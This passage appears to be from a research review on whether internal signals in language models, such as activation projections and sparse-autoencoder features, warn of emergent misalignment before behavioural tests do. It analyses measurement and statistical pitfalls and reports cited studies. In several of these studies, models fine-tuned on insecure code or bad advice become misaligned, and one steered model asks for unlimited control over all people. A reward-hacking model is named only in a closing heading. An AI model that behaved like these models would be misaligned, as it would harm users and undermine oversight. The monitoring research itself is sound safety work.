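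A signal that precedes misalignment is also of little use if it appears during harmless fine-tuning. In seven runs that became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models had acquired, on average, 93% of their skill at the training task before misalignment appeared. That skill comes well before misalignment, but it would be a very poor indicator because it rises in every successful run, including harmless ones. A good control changes only the harmfulness of the data and keeps the topic, format and number of steps the same. Nghiem and colleagues built one from a set of dangerous answers about extreme sports by having GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each prompt.

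The signal should also improve on predictions of later behaviour made from simpler measurements, such as the training loss, the step number or a small behavioural test. Nghiem and colleagues showed that their monitor performs much better than training loss, but they fitted it to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. A monitor could predict that rate perfectly and still give no advance warning. Someone who wants advance warning should fit the signal to the misalignment rate some number of steps later and check whether it still outperforms the simpler measurements.

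The signal should still change before safety declines when the same run is repeated with new seeds. If one run has a lead of 60 steps and five have no lead, the average is 10 steps, which describes none of them. Checkpoints from the same run share their data order and history, so 468 checkpoints from 36 runs are much closer to 36 independent observations than to 468. Nghiem and colleagues account for this by resampling whole runs to compute their confidence intervals.

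Finally, the signal should work on data that wasn't used to choose the direction, the layer or the threshold, since developers who need a warning don't know in advance what is wrong with their data. Nghiem and colleagues refitted their monitor without any of the three datasets of harmful professional advice, and it still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. For three of the four models, this left few or no dangerous checkpoints to fit the monitor on. So the monitor can generalise from one kind of bad data to another, but it has to be fitted on some bad data first.

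A signal may transfer to a new training method better than its threshold does. Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA runs to full fine-tuning of the same models. The monitors still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold they missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. Onset depends on the threshold, so a lead time measured with one training method may not hold for another.

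### Prediction, cause and surrogate endpoints

These criteria test whether a signal predicts behaviour. The matched control comes closest to testing a cause, but it can show only that harmful content changes the signal, not that the signal produces the behaviour. To test that, researchers have to change the signal directly and see whether behaviour changes too, as Nadaf did by removing directions from the activations during fine-tuning.

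A signal can predict safety loss without causing it, just as a falling barometer can predict a storm. Whether it is a cause matters when developers act on the signal, as Du and colleagues did by adding a training penalty that holds a projection steady. If the projection is only a symptom, the penalty could keep it steady while the model's behaviour gets worse.

Granger's work is the best-known attempt to define causality through prediction. Let X be the misalignment rate at each checkpoint and Y the projection. The projection "Granger-causes" misalignment if its past values reduce the error in predicting X:

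error variance of X given past X and past Y < error variance of X given past X alone

Granger's full definition compares predictions made with and without Y, using all other available information in both cases. In practice, the other information is whatever series the researcher includes, so training loss and step number belong in the baseline too. This is a precise version of the requirement that a signal add predictive information to measurements that are easier to collect.

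Granger warned that the result can be spurious when a third series drives both X and Y. In one of his examples, X and Y both contain noisy information about a hidden series A, so Y helps predict X without affecting it. The same could easily happen in fine-tuning. If A is the underlying change in the model, a projection averaged over many prompts may be a less noisy measure of A than a misalignment rate from a few hundred sampled answers. The projection would then help predict the next misalignment rate even if the two changed at the same moment.

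Fine-tuning also fits Granger's mathematics badly. Granger assumed stationary series, whose statistical properties stay constant over time, but a run that ends in misalignment is a one-time change. Granger also saw no way to decide whether one series causes another when both rise in perfectly straight lines, because each is fully predictable from its own past. Two smooth curves from a single run come close to that case, which is a good reason to compare many runs.

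Medicine has a related problem. A trial of breast cancer screening may take many years to show an effect on deaths, so researchers would like to count advanced cancers instead. An earlier or easier measurement of this kind is a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a valid test for whether treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true endpoint. The working criteria are that the surrogate carries information about the death rate, and that

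death rate given surrogate history and treatment = death rate given surrogate history

Once we know a patient's surrogate history, learning which treatment they received should not change our estimate of their risk of death. This is a demanding condition. In cancer screening, for example, the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal, but strict enough that women diagnosed with advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened.

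For fine-tuning, the dataset is the treatment, drift is the surrogate and misalignment is the true endpoint, so two runs with the same drift should be equally misaligned, whatever data produced them. Nghiem and colleagues found that this clearly did not hold when they reduced their seven projections to the single axis along which runs varied most. Two Llama runs had drifted almost equally far along that axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation 29.2%. The full set of seven projections distinguished the two runs.

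Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs, which act through a different pathway. Similarly, a refusal projection might work for comparing harmless instruction datasets but fail for data that cause emergent misalignment.

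Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify, and that they match his definition of a surrogate only when the endpoint is binary. The match therefore holds for whether the misalignment rate crosses a 6% threshold, but not for the rate itself. The criteria are closer to a causal test than Granger's definition is, because researchers assign the treatments and the main criterion requires that no effect of treatment bypass the surrogate. But a projection that perfectly tracked some other change in the model could satisfy them without influencing the model's answers.

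### How thresholds alone can create a lead

Even when a signal's onset reliably comes first, the lead may come entirely from how researchers score behaviour. The logit margin makes this easy to see. Suppose the margins across harmful prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the model complies whenever the margin is negative. Each margin equals μ plus a standard normal number, so it is negative when that number is below −μ. This gives

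compliance rate = Φ(−μ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If fine-tuning lowers μ from 3 to 2, the compliance rate rises from 0.13% to only 2.3%. It doesn't pass 6% until μ has fallen to about 1.55.

Suppose a developer monitors the mean margin on 100 prompts. The standard error of the mean is 1/√100 = 0.1, so an alarm set three standard errors below the starting value trips at μ = 2.7, when the compliance rate is still 0.35%. If μ falls by 0.01 per training step, the margin alarm trips at step 30 and the compliance rate passes 6% at about step 145, which gives a lead time of 115 steps.

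In this model, however, the margin starts to fall and the compliance rate starts to rise at the same first step, so nothing internal changes before behaviour does. The lead comes entirely from thresholding. Each margin is converted to a yes or a no, and the alarm goes off only when the share of yeses reaches 6%.

Equalising the false-alarm rates removes only part of the lead. At the starting value of μ, the margin alarm has about a 0.13% chance of a false alarm at each reading. The table compares it with the 6% rule and with two behavioural alarms that have slightly lower false-alarm rates:

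| Alarm | Typically trips at μ = | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin on 100 prompts, three standard errors below the start | 2.70 | 30 |
| Compliance rate above 6% | 1.55 | 145 |
| At least 3 compliant answers to 100 prompts | 1.93 | 107 |
| At least 27 compliant answers to 10,000 prompts | 2.79 | 21 |

With 10,000 prompts, the behavioural test would detect the change before the margin did. So the margin's lead comes mostly from extracting more information from each prompt. That lead can still be useful, since reading 100 margins takes far less work than generating and judging 10,000 answers, but it doesn't support the idea that internal structure erodes before behaviour does. Real margins also may not be normally distributed. If a few prompts start much closer to zero than the rest, behaviour will change sooner and the lead will shrink.

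In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the same argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is p⁵, so raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the score from 8% to 59%. When they scored the same GPT-3 outputs by how many digits were wrong, the apparent jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but generated more test data, they found that the smaller models also did better than chance. More than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

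Nghiem and colleagues' behavioural measure has a second threshold besides the 6% one. An answer counts as misaligned only if the judge scores its alignment below 30. Answers could get steadily worse for some time without crossing either threshold.

Some sudden changes persist under better measurement, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate pretraining checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Performance still rose sharply only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports jumps that occur together in several continuous measures, so the choice of a single metric is unlikely to explain them. Behaviour may therefore change abruptly in some fine-tuning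 runs, but confirming this requires a continuous measure.

### A fairer behavioural measure

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use a measure that would suit this comparison. Each of their test prompts comes with two fixed answers, one aligned and one misaligned. Let q be the average log probability per token that a model gives to an answer. The model's preference for the misaligned answer, and the shift in that preference caused by fine-tuning, are:

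S = q(misaligned answer) − q(aligned answer)

ΔS = S(fine-tuned model) − S(original model)

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. On ten validation prompts, the average ΔS was 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 respectively. A shift of 0.29 means the per-token probability of the misaligned answer, relative to the aligned one, grew by about a third. When the models wrote their own answers to a separate set of 168 prompts, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of those answers were misaligned, in the same order.

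ΔS has no threshold, so it can register small changes. Computing it takes one forward pass over each prompt and answer, with no generated answers or judge. Because it comes from logits, it is an internal signal as defined earlier. But it describes which answers the model is likely to give, so it is a much fairer comparison for a middle-layer projection than a 6% rule. If the projection crosses its threshold before the misalignment rate does but at the same time as ΔS, it probably appears to lead only because the misalignment rate is too coarse to show the change earlier. If the projection also precedes ΔS at an equal false-alarm rate, that would be evidence that something inside the model changes before its likely answers do.

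Haseeb and Tahir point out that ΔS doesn't directly estimate how often a model misbehaves. On nine further prompts, their three models had an S between −0.022 and 0.013, meaning the two answers were about equally likely per token, and between 39% and 51% of the answers the models generated were misaligned. The fixed answers all came from the model trained on medical advice, so part of the shift could reflect that model's style. Haseeb and Tahir also calculated ΔS only for finished models, so their results don't show when it starts to change during training.

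A simpler option is to average the judge's alignment scores instead of counting how many fall below 30. This still requires generating and judging answers, but the average would fall as answers got worse, even before they counted as misaligned.

### Could behaviour really change late and steeply?

A continuous measure removes the artefact, but some continuous measures of alignment may still start to change late. This follows from the quartic-growth theory of Springer and colleagues, in which loss of alignment grows with at least the fourth power of training time.

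The theory depends on three conditions. Safe behaviour has to depend strongly on only a few directions in weight space. The initial fine-tuning gradient has to miss those directions almost entirely. And the curvature of the fine-tuning loss has to bend the path of training towards them. If g is the initial gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the change in the weights after a short time t is

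−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g + smaller terms

The gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so the first term contributes almost nothing there. Movement in those directions comes mainly from the second term and grows with t². Springer and colleagues also assume that the starting model's answers already match the ideal ones exactly. The slope is zero at that optimum, so the damage grows with the square of the movement, which makes it proportional to t⁴.

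Thresholds on answers do not contribute to this slow start, because the theory defines loss of alignment as a fall in the average log probability of ideal answers, a continuous quantity.

ΔS would probably be less affected. The zero slope applies to an average over all the answers the model might ideally give, and there is no reason to expect a single fixed pair of answers to be at such an optimum. Under the theory's assumptions, ΔS could start to change as soon as the weights do, which is another reason to use it in the comparison.

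The assumptions are strong. An appendix replaces the exact match with a weaker condition, but the proof still covers only early training and treats it as smooth, continuous descent, whereas real fine-tuning takes discrete, noisy steps. The condition on the gradient is also more plausible for harmless data than for harmful data, which may move the model along the sensitive directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues show that in that case the movement grows in proportion to t and the loss of alignment in proportion to t².

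The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on the loss of alignment is a t⁴ term minus an error term that can be of order t³. When t is small enough, a t³ error is larger than the t⁴ term, so the bound can be negative and guarantee nothing in the early period the theory is about. Quartic growth may still occur, but the theorem doesn't prove it. A direct test would save checkpoints very frequently at the start of a run and plot the logarithm of the alignment loss against the logarithm of the step number. A slope near 4 would support the theory, while a slope near 2 would suggest that training was moving the sensitive weights from the beginning.

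## Why do behavioural evaluations vary across seeds and repeats?

Any lead time depends on the step at which a behavioural evaluation first detects a problem, but two evaluations of the same model can disagree. Part of the disagreement is chance, because models sample their answers at random. The rest comes from the researchers' choice of questions, judge and threshold. Repeating a training run with a new seed adds further variation because it produces a different model. A judge may also score a model as unsafe when it has only lost the ability to write sensible replies. Collecting more answers will average out the sampling noise but won't correct this error.

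### Asking the same model twice

Fraser and colleagues gave the same models 440 unsafe instructions five times, sampling answers at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and zero gives greedy decoding. The harmfulness score, which is the share of instructions a model helped with, varied enough between repeats that a researcher's conclusion could depend on chance. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, a Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly scolded the user in one answer and wrote the abuse in another.

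The scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One likely reason is that fine-tuning moves the model's chance of complying closer to 50% on more of the prompts. In the earlier example, the logit margin falls from 3.2 to 0.8 and the chance of complying rises from about 4% to 31%. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.21. Evaluations therefore become less repeatable as safety starts to weaken, when developers most need precise results.

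Setting the temperature to zero makes answers repeatable, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A temperature of zero effectively rounds each probability to 0 or 1, so a prompt with a 40% chance of compliance would count as perfectly safe. In Miller's true-or-false example, this triples the variance between questions. It can also shift the average score. Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models had higher average harmfulness scores at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while their Mistral models showed no clear difference.

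### How much can 400 answers show?

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time and an evaluation collects 400 independent answers. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.7 percentage points

If a model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time, a sample of 400 answers will contain 8 misaligned ones on average, but repeats would commonly give anything from 3 to 14, or 0.75% to 3.5%. At this sample size, a change from 2% to 3% between two checkpoints would be very hard to detect.

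A model that sometimes gives misaligned answers can still give none in a sample of 400. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%. A developer who sees 0 out of 400 can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.75%. At that rate, a model would misbehave about 7,500 times in a million conversations.

These figures assume 400 independent answers, but studies of emergent misalignment often ask a few questions many times. For example, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints on eight questions, with 50 answers to each. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so 50 answers to one question provide less information than one answer to each of 50 questions.

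Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts. With n questions and K answers to each, it is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Sampling more answers per question reduces the noise within each question but not the variation between questions. Suppose an evaluation asks eight questions 50 times each and finds eight misaligned answers, all to the same question. That question has a misalignment rate of 16% and the other seven have rates of zero, so the overall rate is 2%. The standard error calculated from the eight question averages is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if all 400 answers are treated as independent. For estimating how the model behaves on questions of this kind, the 400 answers give only about as much precision as 49 independent ones.

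Survey statisticians express the same loss as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(K − 1), where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question and K is the number of answers per question. Here ρ is about 0.15 and the design effect is about 8.2, so the 400 answers are equivalent to roughly 49 independent ones. Software such as *evalci* (2026) accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions instead of single answers. But eight questions are too few for this method to be reliable, because such corrections tend to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

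When Schreiber and Goldstein put the eight questions to GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure and secure code, the models' alignment scores differed by 32 points on a question about the model's wish, but by only 2 points on a message from a user who has had enough of her husband. An evaluation made up of questions like the second would have shown almost no difference between the models.

A developer who only wants to know whether the model has changed between two checkpoints can give both the same eight questions. The choice of questions then affects both scores, so only the randomness within each question remains. In the example, this gives a standard error of about 0.65 points per checkpoint, slightly smaller than with 400 independent answers. Sampling 50 answers per question is therefore a reasonable way to track behaviour on those eight questions during a run, but it gives little information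 about how the model would respond to other questions.

### Training the same model twice

Fraser and colleagues' results varied most across their five seeds for Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs of fine-tuning on Dolly. One version of the model helped with 73% of the unsafe instructions and another with 82%.

Fraser and colleagues measured these scores at temperature 0.7, so the gap includes sampling noise as well as the effect of the seed. With 440 prompts and rates near 78%, sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five equally safe models would typically spread over less than 5 points. The 9-point gap suggests real differences between the models produced by different seeds, although it was the largest of 20 comparisons (two models, two datasets and five checkpoints). They also tested every version at temperature zero, where the seed accounts for all the remaining variation.

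Since all five versions were still clearly less safe than the original, the seed changed the size of the loss but not the verdict.

With emergent misalignment, the verdict itself can depend on the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. They had each version complete 240 sentences three times and scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They then subtracted the insecure version's average from the secure version's. A positive gap means that the insecure code did more damage. Besides the two models with a significant gap on both seeds, three had one on a single seed. These are the results for those five and for one other model:

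| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Last safe step of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | 8 and 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | 24 and 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | 28 (second seed) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | 36 (second seed) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | 32 (second seed) |
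| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | none reported |

Llama-3.1-70B's result was significant on the second seed but missed the conventional cut-off of 0.05 by 0.001 on the first. This does not show that the model became misaligned on one seed and stayed aligned on the other, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one is often not itself significant.

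For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the gaps and their p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 for the first seed and 0.9 for the second. The gaps differ by 0.95, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.4, so the results are compatible with an identical effect on both seeds. If the other two models' second gaps have standard errors similar to their first, their seeds don't differ significantly either.

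The two seeds disagree most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein class as showing no emergent misalignment. Its two gaps have opposite signs and are almost three standard errors apart. With 11 models tested on both seeds, one such difference could still be due to chance. The calculation also understates the standard errors because it treats three completions of the same sentence as independent.

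Two seeds are also too few to estimate how often a model becomes misaligned. If half of all possible seeds produced the effect, a study with two seeds would find it in both a quarter of the time, in neither a quarter of the time, and in only one half the time. Testing whether internal signals change before behaviour does would take considerably more seeds.

### Did the runs differ, or only the measurements?

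Evaluating each finished model again with more answers can show whether a difference in scores comes from sampling noise or from the models themselves. Sampling noise shrinks as the number of answers grows, while a real difference between models stays.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control how large the weight updates are at each stage of training. They looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another while staying better aligned. The largest alignment advantage they found this way shrank as they enlarged the evaluation sample, roughly following a power law, so most of it was probably noise. They varied the schedule rather than the seed, but the same check would work for differences between seeds.

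In other cases, the trained models themselves differ. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) replaced part of Qwen2.5-0.5B's upper layers with random weights, using 80 seeds, and continued training each copy on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, the copies split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above chance. The split remained when performance was measured with a continuous loss instead of accuracy, so a threshold in the accuracy metric didn't cause it.

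An average over runs like these does not describe any individual run. The timing may also vary between runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that small Pythia language models, trained from ten random starting points per size, acquire some capabilities abruptly and at random times during training.

Both studies concern capabilities, and randomising part of a model disturbs it much more than reshuffling its fine-tuning data. They show that seeds can produce separate outcomes, but not that safety loss behaves this way. Schreiber and Goldstein used only two seeds per model, too few to show whether it does.

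### The questions decide what counts as misaligned

More answers and more seeds won't help if the evaluation's questions cover the wrong things. Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, and the researchers drop those on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and compared EMERGE's results with the misalignment rate on the usual eight questions.

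EMERGE expresses each change as a fraction of the most the model could have worsened. If a model was deceptive on 60% of items before fine-tuning and 72% afterwards, its deception rate rose by 12 of a possible 40 percentage points, a shift of 0.30.

The eight questions tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In a typical pair, the most divergent behaviour differed by 0.28, whereas resampling the test items for a single model produced differences of about 0.07. Large differences were most often in deception. Each model was trained with only one seed, so some of these differences might disappear or reverse in a repeat.

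Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. One of the maths datasets also produced a rate of 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. If an internal signal had fired during those runs, a researcher testing it as an early warning against only the eight questions would have counted a false alarm, even though the signal might have been responding to a real change that the questions missed.

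Tests of refusal have a similar problem. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on grade-school maths problems, its harmfulness rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench, the source of Fraser and colleagues' 440 instructions. Its rate was above the original's on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of prompts chosen for their clearly harmful intent. The same judge scored both sets, so whether fine-tuning appeared to make this model safer or less safe depended on the prompts used.

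### Judges and cut-offs

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers several times, changing only the scoring method. The answers came from a Llama model they had fine-tuned on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music. The share of answers counted as misaligned was 3.72% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.02% with GPT-5 mini. Under the 6% rule that Nghiem and colleagues use for dangerous checkpoints, this model would be classed as dangerous only when GPT-5 mini was the judge.

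Whether a score exactly at the cut-off counts as misaligned can matter even more. For a model trained on legal data, the misalignment rate was 26.87% when an answer had to score below 30 and 42.00% when a score of exactly 30 also counted, evidently because the judge tended to give round scores. Gupta and colleagues solved this by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of taking the most likely score. The average almost never lands on exactly 30, and both rules then gave 32.71%.

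Judges can be consistent and still disagree with each other, and rerunning the same judge doesn't reveal the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 100 completions three times, and 94% received the same score every time. GPT-4.1-mini's scores for those completions differed from Claude's by an average of 2.3 points out of 10.

A constant bias matters less when researchers compare checkpoints within a run, because it affects all of them. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied its cut-off for misaligned answers between 50 and 90. The rates changed, but the direction of change after fine-tuning stayed the same across four models and three tasks. A constant bias has more effect on the measured onset. If a stricter cut-off halves every measured rate, the rate still rises during training but reaches the 6% onset threshold later, or never.

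A judge model's bias is a bigger problem if it changes during fine-tuning. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences between answers by up to 98%. Fine-tuning often changes a model's tone. If a model stops apologising at step 50 and starts giving dangerous advice at step 100, a judge that scores apologetic answers as safer could report a loss of safety far too early.

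Different judges may also measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored their Alpaca-trained models with one judge for compliance and another, Llama Guard 3, for harmfulness. For Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose overall between the first and fifth passes while harmfulness fell. Both results can be right, because a model can try to help with a bad request and produce something useless. One of Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models, asked for insults to use on a relative over politics, rambled about the economy instead. The compliance judge labelled this as helping, while a toxicity classifier gave it 0.04 out of 1.

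### When a broken model looks unsafe

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem in Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science questions, where every correct answer is a single letter. The models learned this format so thoroughly that they also used it for unsafe prompts. One Qwen3-4B version answered most of these prompts with a single character, and Llama Guard marked many of those single characters unsafe.

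The effect on measured harmfulness could be large. The Qwen3-8B version with the highest accuracy on the science questions had a measured harmfulness rate of 36%, up from 7% before fine-tuning. Anyone who saw only that number would conclude that training on science questions had badly damaged the model's safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. High perplexity is a sign that the answers may no longer make sense.

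Most studies of emergent misalignment discard incoherent answers before calculating the rate of misaligned answers, which leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative sample. Of the 1,200 answers that Gupta and colleagues collected from the model trained on harmless tastes, 918 were coherent enough to count.

Even coherent answers can reflect lost knowledge rather than a change in values, particularly in tests of factual accuracy. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested science knowledge, maths and instruction-following separately. Of their eight models, Ministral-3-14B shifted furthest towards misbehaviour, but it also lost an average of 6.7 percentage points of capability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be due to that loss. Capability loss can't be the whole explanation, however, because Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much and shifted less than half as far.

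Fine-tuning on any unusual data may also cause some deterioration. Gupta and colleagues' harmless art and music data produced a misalignment rate of 5.88% with the averaged scoring method, just below the 6% threshold. A developer who treats every crossing of that threshold as a sign of bad training data would probably raise many false alarms, which is another reason to include a harmless control.

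### How noise moves the onset

Suppose a model's true misalignment rate starts at 2% and rises by half a percentage point every 10 steps, so it first exceeds 6% at the step 90 checkpoint. If a projection with negligible noise tracks the true rate exactly and crosses its own threshold at step 90, the correct lead time is zero.

The researcher, however, estimates the rate from 400 independent answers at each checkpoint, with a standard error of about one percentage point as the rate approaches 6%. If onset is the first checkpoint with a measured rate above 6%, false crossings make it too early in 69% of runs. It is correct in 19% and late in 12%. The typical measured onset is step 80, and most measured onsets fall between steps 50 and 100. The projection therefore appears to lag behind behaviour by 10 steps. The same error would typically hide a real lead of 10 steps.

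A cautious researcher might wait until the rate is significantly above 6%, which requires at least 33 misaligned answers out of 400. With the same model and projection, the typical behavioural onset is then step 110, and the projection appears to lead by 20 steps.

Schreiber and Goldstein's rule tends to date the onset of misalignment too late for another reason. They call a checkpoint safe if the insecure and secure versions don't differ significantly, and they search backwards from the end of training for the last safe one. A small evaluation misses many real differences, so more checkpoints look safe. A single non-significant result late in the run, even if it arose by chance, can also make the onset appear later, despite several earlier checkpoints being clearly misaligned.

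Noise in the test may explain some of the variation in the models' last safe steps. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, when the model had acquired 97% and 75%, respectively, of its skill at writing insecure code. Yet the final gaps were nearly the same, at 1.02 and 1.21. DeepSeek-V3.1 had gaps at least two and a half times as large, which are easier to distinguish from noise, and its last safe step was 8 in both runs. Qwen's two runs may have started to go wrong at different steps, or the test may have been too weak to show precisely when the problem began.

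The same caution applies to the finding that misalignment appears only after a model has learned most of its task, because a more sensitive evaluation might have detected it sooner. Whether misalignment appears that late also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the same benchmark, and none had a safe checkpoint after step 4. By the last safe step, the training loss had fallen, on average, by only 39% of its eventual drop. Part of the difference from insecure code arises because bad medical advice is much closer to the benchmark's questions about harm and safety.

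More seeds would show how widely onset varies, but they wouldn't remove the errors in the worked example. The first rule tends to place behavioural onset too early and the second too late in every batch of runs, so averaging over a hundred runs would make the estimated lead time more precise without correcting the bias.

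## Do internal signals respond to less harmful data than behavioural tests need?

In two experiments that varied the share of bad training data, an internal signal responded at a much lower share than behavioural tests did. In OpenAI's experiment, a feature inside GPT-4o rose when 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25% or 75%, depending on the subject. But the size of that gap depends heavily on the behavioural test, and later researchers found misaligned answers at 5% by changing the prompts.

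### OpenAI's mixture experiment

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each and varied how many of the examples were bad. They mixed secure code with insecure code in one series, and correct health advice with subtly incorrect advice in the other, such as telling someone who gets nosebleeds in the sauna to take aspirin beforehand.

They used the same 44 prompts for both measurements. The misalignment score was the share of answers that a grader model rated 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of malice. The internal signal was the rise in the average activation of their "toxic persona" sparse-autoencoder feature.

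With 5% bad data (300 examples), the feature had already risen substantially in both series, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% (1,500 examples) for health advice and at 75% (4,500 examples) for code, where the misalignment was still mild.

The 44 general questions may need a high dose of harmful data to produce misaligned answers partly because they have little to do with code or health. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. In all 12 settings, the more distant prompts produced less misalignment after fine-tuning. But distance doesn't explain why the feature rose on those same 44 questions while the answers stayed clean. The feature may be a more sensitive measure, because its average can reflect shifts too small to push any answer up to a rating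 of 4.

### Choosing and steering the feature

Wang and colleagues label the toxic persona feature "#10" because its average rise in activation across nine misaligned models was the tenth largest. Eight of those models were trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code.

They first steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidate features at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. They then tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 features with the strongest effects and kept the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. Feature #10 produced the most misalignment. When a prompt offered one wish, the steered model output a request for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Subtracting the same direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

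They also found a reason training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. Steering the original model with it lowered the training loss on every incorrect-advice dataset, so activating the feature alone helps the model predict bad answers. However, the same steering raised the loss on almost all the correct-advice datasets. In a 5% mixture, training on the other 95% of the examples should therefore weaken the feature, so its rise there is a little surprising.

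The way the feature was selected weakens the case for early warning, because one of the misaligned models used to pick it was trained on insecure code. The code series therefore shows that a feature chosen partly for its response to a full dataset of insecure code also responds to a small amount. The health series is somewhat more independent of the selection, because the ranking used obviously wrong advice and the mixtures used subtly wrong advice.

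The feature is also the best of the ten that passed the steering tests. Not all of them rose with the share of bad data, and the satire features seemed less effective at detecting it. A developer who had chosen one of the weaker features might have seen no clear warning at 5% bad data.

Wang and colleagues showed that the search can start without a misalignment test. When they ranked the features by their change on the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million. Someone reading descriptions of the top 100 might well notice it. But the models used for that ranking were trained entirely on bad data, and the feature could rank much lower in a model trained on a 5% mixture.

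A decline in a normally active feature is another possible signal. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used the same method to find features that weakened after training on bad advice. The feature that weakened most is normally strongest at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, subtracting many of the features that helped to realign models did little to make GPT-4o misaligned. This suggests that training on bad advice both weakens protective features and strengthens harmful ones, so the erosion account and its main rival may each be partly right. The experiment didn't vary the share of bad advice in the training data, so it doesn't show whether the protective features weaken at 5%.

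### The reward-hacking model

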